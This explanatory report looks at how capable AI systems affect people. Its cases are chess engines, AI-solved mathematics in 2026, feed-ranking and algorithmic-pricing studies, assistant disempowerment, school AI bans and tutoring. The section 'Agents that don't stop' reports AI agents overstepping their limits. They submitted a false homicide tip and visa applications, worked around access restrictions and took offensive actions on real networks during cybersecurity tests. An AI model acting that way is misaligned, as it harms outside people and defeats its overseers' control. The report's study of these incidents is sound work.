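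A good chess player may choose a move because it is hard for the opponent to answer. Say a safe move leads to a draw, worth half a point, while a trap wins if the opponent misses the right reply and loses if he finds it. The trap is the better choice if he will miss the reply more than half the time, yet an engine would classify it as a blunder. Anderson and colleagues mention a milder case, in which two moves both lead to a draw with best play but one gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. They leave this kind of play out of their analysis.

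Other work suggests the omission matters. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compared chess players with an engine of about their strength and found that players could get better results by departing from its choices. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that some positions engines rate as equal favour one side when humans play them.

Modern chess engines are efficient relative to human players, meaning that the players cannot predict the engines' errors. A player can still be right to ignore an engine's advice, because the engine looks for the best move against the best replies, while she has to beat a tired human. When people are judged against a system that outperforms them, they can end up being judged by its goal as well, without anyone deciding that they should be.

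Engines also changed what players do before and after games. Professionals memorise long openings prepared with an engine. Some now compete in a version of chess that shuffles the starting position, which makes such preparation nearly useless. But engines have not driven people away from the game. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, helped by the pandemic and a popular television series.

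Chess engines have had very different effects under different rules. In correspondence chess, players have days to choose a move, and the international federation allows them to consult engines. Nearly all correspondence games at the highest level end in draws. Ordinary tournaments ban engines, and grandmasters still win and lose games. The engines have the same goals and abilities in both cases, so the difference comes from what each group of players decided to allow.

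### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians have had months rather than decades to adjust to AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, using very roughly $100 to $1,000 worth of computing for each result. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*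 (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he was stunned to recognise one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The work took about six weeks and produced some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says mathematicians knew the proof was correct before they understood it, and some began writing a version that people could read.

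By djbinder's count, mathematicians went from resolving less than one of the most-discussed problems a year, on average, to seeing more than one resolved each week. The change is clearly large, but counts of solved problems are a crude measure of progress, as *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out. Solving a famous problem may lead to a new theory or to nothing further. Researchers' output has also risen, with paper submissions to the main online archive doubling in some areas in less than a year.

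### The people who planned to become mathematicians

In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three graduate students at MIT, report survey answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, and about 9% said it had risen. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* adds that 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could become permanent, and 7% expected AI to make it easier.

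These answers show the direction of the change but not its size, so a drop from 90% to 85% in someone's chance of staying counts the same as a drop from 90% to 10%. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in the United States, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. But they answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the survey may understate how discouraged they are now.

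Many respondents disliked the tools but used them anyway. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 55% disliked using AI for research, 31% liked it, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. 凤凰网 reports that more than 60% of those who used AI paid for a subscription themselves, and that about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. They seem to have paid mainly because they feared falling behind colleagues who paid.

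Mathematicians also became more secretive because they knew their colleagues could use AI. They used to discuss half-finished ideas freely, partly because a rival would need months to turn one into a proof. One respondent described a visitor who heard about a group's unsolved problem and agreed to work on it with them without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group a complete proof that an AI had written. Other respondents said they had stopped mentioning their current work at conferences or listing ideas for future research in their papers.

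Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining the machines' proofs. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave the field if that were the only work left. Some doubted that anyone would pay for such work for long, or that it would remain a human job.

### How institutions responded

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to companies treating unsolved problems merely as tests for their models. More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, dissented in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the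 standard of understanding has always changed, and that people have already written some proofs that no individual can fully absorb.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, complaining that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has little sympathy for this complaint, though he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. He expects that the new ideas would eventually have practical uses if people understood them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics. He acknowledges that one could avoid this conclusion by letting AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

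Funding came fairly quickly. In October, the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of research, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt, and Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reports OpenAI's contribution. The programme will pay for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. Critics replied that $15 million would fund only a few dozen two-year research posts and that the programme did little for people who needed long-term jobs.

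Publishing and hiring are changing more slowly. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau is founding a journal of AI-assisted mathematics. Over half the respondents to the MIT survey gave their department's response to AI a failing mark, and most departments still have no clear rules for judging a job applicant's AI-assisted papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. They want mathematicians to care less about who proved a result first and more about who understands it. Both work at MIT, but the proposals are their own, not the department's policy.

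### Contests and theorems

As djbinder points out, professional Go players could keep competing with one another however strong the programs became. Go and chess federations could preserve the contest by banning machines from it, because spectators and sponsors wanted to watch people. Mathematics is different because a theorem proved by a machine is still proved. A mathematical society can run competitions for humans, but it can't ban a proof, and if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis first, those competitions would not bring back the chance for a person to do so.

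Mathematicians still have some choice about what happens to their profession. The most common reasons respondents to the MIT survey gave for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, followed by solving problems. Universities, however, have hired mathematicians largely for what they had proved. AI therefore took over the work that got mathematicians hired before it took away what many of them valued. If universities had rewarded teaching and explanation more, the same systems might have done less damage to young people's prospects.

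OpenAI could have offered its solutions privately to the people working on each problem, or released hints and let them finish. Its model would have been just as capable, but fewer researchers would have lost months of work in one day. The model's goal of finding proofs was harmless, but its effect on people depended partly on what OpenAI wanted.

The three fields partly support the response reading. In each, people came to judge their own work by what a machine could do and began to suspect colleagues of secretly using one. This did not require the systems to have it as a goal. But the effects on careers, rules and the quality of human work varied considerably, and the communities' values explain much of the variation. That counts against the idea that outperforming people has a standard set of social consequences.

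People may adapt more easily in these fields than elsewhere. A game has a winner, and the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so people soon agreed that the machines were better. No similar test could settle whether an AI had designed a better school system, so people might resist its advice for longer or follow it without noticing its mistakes. Chess referees can also enforce a ban on AI by searching players for hidden phones, but a country that banned AI from its factories could not make its competitors do the same.

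These systems also produced only moves and proofs, so, like the pricing programs, they provide little evidence about what a system with wider powers would do. The models that solved mathematical problems in 2026 are more general. People already use similar models to write software, run businesses and seek advice, and the models' actions in these roles can affect people who never agreed to take part.

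## Observed effects of AI systems in wide use

Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that, though not superintelligent, choose what they read, set the prices they pay or advise them on their private lives. Companies or researchers sometimes change what a system optimises while its users stay the same, which helps to separate the effects of its particular objective from the effects of having a powerful optimiser in so many lives.

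### Switching a feed's ranking on and off

Social media sites once showed people the newest posts first. Most now use an algorithm that predicts which posts each person will like, share or reply to, and puts those near the top. In 2020, Meta let academics give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the US presidential election. These users spent less time on the sites and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. This result alone does not establish that ranking has little political effect.

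Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a gap in that reasoning. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Three-quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment turned the ranking off for some and on for others.

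Turning it off changed none of the political attitudes, just as at Meta. Turning it on changed several:

| People who began with a chronological feed | Kept it | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33% | 41% |
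| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% |

Party loyalty, hostility towards the other party and satisfaction with life stayed about the same whichever way people switched.

The accounts people follow probably explain much of the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. The ranked feed had a slightly higher share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17% against 15%) and a much lower share of posts from news organisations (11% against 27%). People new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the experiment, turning the ranking on had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in those chronological feeds by about 60%. Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out the alternative explanation that people who had chosen a chronological feed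 were different to begin with.

Any algorithm that ranks well for engagement should make people use a site more, whoever owns it. The political shift is harder to generalise, and Gauthier and colleagues think it depends on the period and the owner's preferences. But the owner's preferences can't fully explain it, because an earlier study found that the ranking Twitter introduced in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, also favoured right-wing posts.

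Two other studies changed what the ranking favoured instead of removing it. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that people did not prefer the political posts it chose. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users also saw fewer posts from the other political side. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

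These studies are about as close as researchers have come to changing the values of a system in wide use. The effects changed with the ranking, which suggests that powerful ranking systems don't all affect people's politics in the same way.

However, all these experiments changed the feeds of a limited group and left everyone else's the same, so they are least able to measure the effects that depend most on scale. For example, if politicians write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, those posts also appear in chronological feeds, and comparing the two feeds won't detect the change.

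### Petrol and rent

In simulations, pricing programs that seek only profit can learn to keep prices high. Economists could look for the same effect among real sellers at German petrol stations, because the stations' prices are public and pricing software that learns from experience became widely available there in 2017.

For *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if, within four weeks, it changed in at least two of four ways, such as altering its prices more often or reacting faster to rivals. About a fifth of stations did, most of them around the summer of 2017.

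Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For example, a station might have bought the software because a new housing estate had brought more customers. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, which should depend less on local conditions.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises results showing that adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins, the difference between price and costs, by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station had adopted. A margin of 8 cents a litre would become 9.2 cents after a 15% rise and 11.2 cents after a 40% rise. An earlier draft by Assad gave lower figures, 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted,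 so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The pattern of the increases is clearer than their size. Assad and colleagues found no increase at stations without local competitors, and none in small markets where only some stations had adopted the software. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, stations without rivals should have gained too. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match a rise. This makes cutting prices less worthwhile, much as in the simulations.

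The software had the same goal, profit, at stations with and without rivals, so that goal alone was not enough to raise margins. Rival stations also had to be using such software. Nobody has compared these stations with others using equally capable software that has a different goal, such as selling as much petrol as possible without making a loss. That would more directly test the claim that AI can have such effects whatever its values.

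Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others in the United States brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents for blocks of flats and drew on private data from competing landlords. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that rents in buildings with such software rose more in booms and fell more in slumps, which suggests that the software partly helped landlords respond better to demand. They also found signs of coordination, which they estimated added about $25 a month to the rent of a typical flat. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month in December 2024.

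In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice without admitting wrongdoing. Its software may no longer use rivals' private data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train it only on private data that is at least a year old. The company must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents. Landlords can still use the software to earn as much as possible, so if rents fall as a result of the settlement, it will be because the software's information and design changed, not its objective.

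### Letting an assistant decide

Chatbots influence people one conversation at a time, which makes their effects harder to see than a price. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a single week in December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, which is narrower than the loss of influence over society that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her in three ways:

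- She comes to believe something false, such as that the forest is only scrubland.
- She adopts a value judgment that isn't really hers, such as that jobs matter more than wildlife.
- She acts against her own values, for instance by submitting a public comment that the assistant wrote and that misstates her position.

A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They had another Claude model rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a partner or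 relative a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that the message "wasn't me".

These shares are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. The true figures could be higher, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot. They could also be lower, because the automatic ratings were imperfect. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale.

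The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. Users often asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, and when it did, they built on the answer. The study did not compare these users with people who took the same problem to a friend, and a friend might also have taken their side.

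Users rated these conversations above average. Ratings were lower when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but they were above average even when users had apparently adopted a false belief. Developers have long used such ratings in training, so a company trying to please its users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

Sharma and colleagues then tested how much the objective matters. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used different scoring rules to select the best answer. When the scoring rule was a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing from more answers hardly changed how often the selected one was disempowering. Of two other rules, one selected a disempowering answer whenever there was one, and the other avoided them whenever it could.

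A rule for avoiding such answers can make a large difference without a more capable model. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being disempowering, the chance that all 32 were would be 0.8<sup>32</sup>, or less than one in a thousand, so there would almost always be an alternative. But the rule isn't obviously a good one, because the researchers counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering if the user was leaving the judgment to Claude. Someone who asks whether a violent partner's behaviour is acceptable may be better off with a plain no.

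### Sounding alike and studying the same things

Advice can help each person who takes it and still make the group's work less varied. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, and some of them could ask GPT-4 for ideas. Readers thought the stories written with its help were better on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

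Writing with a language model doesn't always make people's essays more alike. In an experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 38 writers wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the further training reduced the variety and that sharing a model was not enough to do so. A developer who valued variety might be able to get much of it back.

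A larger study found a similar narrowing in science. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) examined about 41 million research papers and identified those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% smaller, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work were less likely to engage with one another.

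Most of that research predates chatbots. The AI systems had many different objectives, such as classifying images and predicting how molecules behave, yet their overall effect was to narrow the range of questions scientists studied. The likely reason is that AI is most useful where data is already plentiful, which draws scientists towards established questions. This is some of the best observational support for the idea that AI can push society in one direction whatever a particular system is for. It is still weak support for the broader claim that capable AI could reshape society whatever its values, because the scientists all wanted to publish and be cited. A funder who paid for new data on neglected questions could turn the same tools towards them. Because the study was observational, the results may also reflect successful scientists being quicker to adopt AI.

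Capable AI systems don't always reduce variety. Once professional Go players could study with AI, they departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. This may be because players gain by surprising an opponent, whereas scientists can gain by working on what others already cite.

### Agents that don't stop

An agent can affect people who have never used it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the site's records showed that the tip had been classed as spam and had never gone to the police. The police didn't learn of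 it until Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases in which Claude submitted forms it should not have or bypassed limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the forms included 20 visa applications on a US government website, 19 of them in August. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effects. Even if they did little damage, such forms can waste officials' time and, in a murder case, distress a family.

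Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task. This fits the office experiments, in which models took forbidden shortcuts far more often when the approved route was blocked. Getting past obstacles helps with almost any task, so instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour. The murder tip is a less clear example, because Claude had been asked to perform tasks on web pages and seems to have misjudged which pages were safe to practise on.

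More serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without its usual safeguards.

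Anthropic assessed other incidents of this kind and found that the models pursued no goal beyond solving the exercise, and sometimes tried to stop. The models might be excused if they thought everything around them was part of a simulation, but Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. It acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but apparently gave that harm too little weight, so better information alone would not have solved the problem.

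In response, Anthropic has cut off live web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*) and is changing how it trains its models. If the block works, it prevents harm to outside websites during those tests, whatever a model is trying to do. The new training is meant to change what a model does when it has web access, which matters more for customers, since many of them want agents that can use the web.

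### Schools that changed their minds

People also react to AI by restricting it. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices a month later. But by May 2023 the head of New York's schools was ready to embrace ChatGPT, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

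In September 2026, the New York and Los Angeles school districts announced new restrictions on student AI use. New York's ban applies to students through the eighth grade, when they are usually 13 or 14. According to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026), it affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrolment. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

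AI became much more capable between the first bans and the second, but its use in these schools did not simply grow with its abilities. Jedlička objected that gradual disempowerment leaves out this sort of resistance. But schools are a fairly easy example for him, because a district that bans AI doesn't quickly lose pupils to a rival, as a company might lose customers, and students can still use a chatbot at home.

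A school can also change the tool instead of banning it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics practice with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of answers. They did 127% better on the practice problems than the students who practised without AI, and about as well on the exam.

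Both groups used the same underlying model, so changing its instructions was enough to remove most of the harm to learning. That harm was therefore not an unavoidable effect of giving students a capable machine. But the change did not produce better exam results, and the students who used the tutor may have overestimated how much they were learning.

### From current systems to more capable ones

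All these systems still depend on people in ways that a superintelligence might not. A feed can only rank what people post, and a landlord can reject a recommended rent. People may also catch an AI system's bad mistakes, as happened with the false murder tip. A more capable system might avoid such a crude mistake, but if misleading the police served its goals, it would write a more convincing tip. Greater capability could therefore reduce accidental harm while making deliberate harm harder to stop.

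An effect can also reverse as a system improves. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website's software first helps its users and then harms them. Accurate measurements of today's systems may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of more capable ones.

Observed systems also cover a narrow range of objectives. Companies have mostly built them to increase engagement, profit or user satisfaction, so any effects the systems share may come from those aims. Nobody has given hundreds of millions of people an equally capable assistant whose main goal was to preserve local dialects or keep rivers wild. These studies also do not measure effects on nature. AI's most direct effect on nature so far is its use of energy, water and land, which is still small.

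Some findings may extrapolate better to more capable systems because they depend more on people than on the machine's ability. People on X kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, and they would presumably form habits around a more capable system too. If so, correcting a system's objective after a few years would not return people to where they would have been without it. How far they ended up from there would still depend on what the system had shown them.
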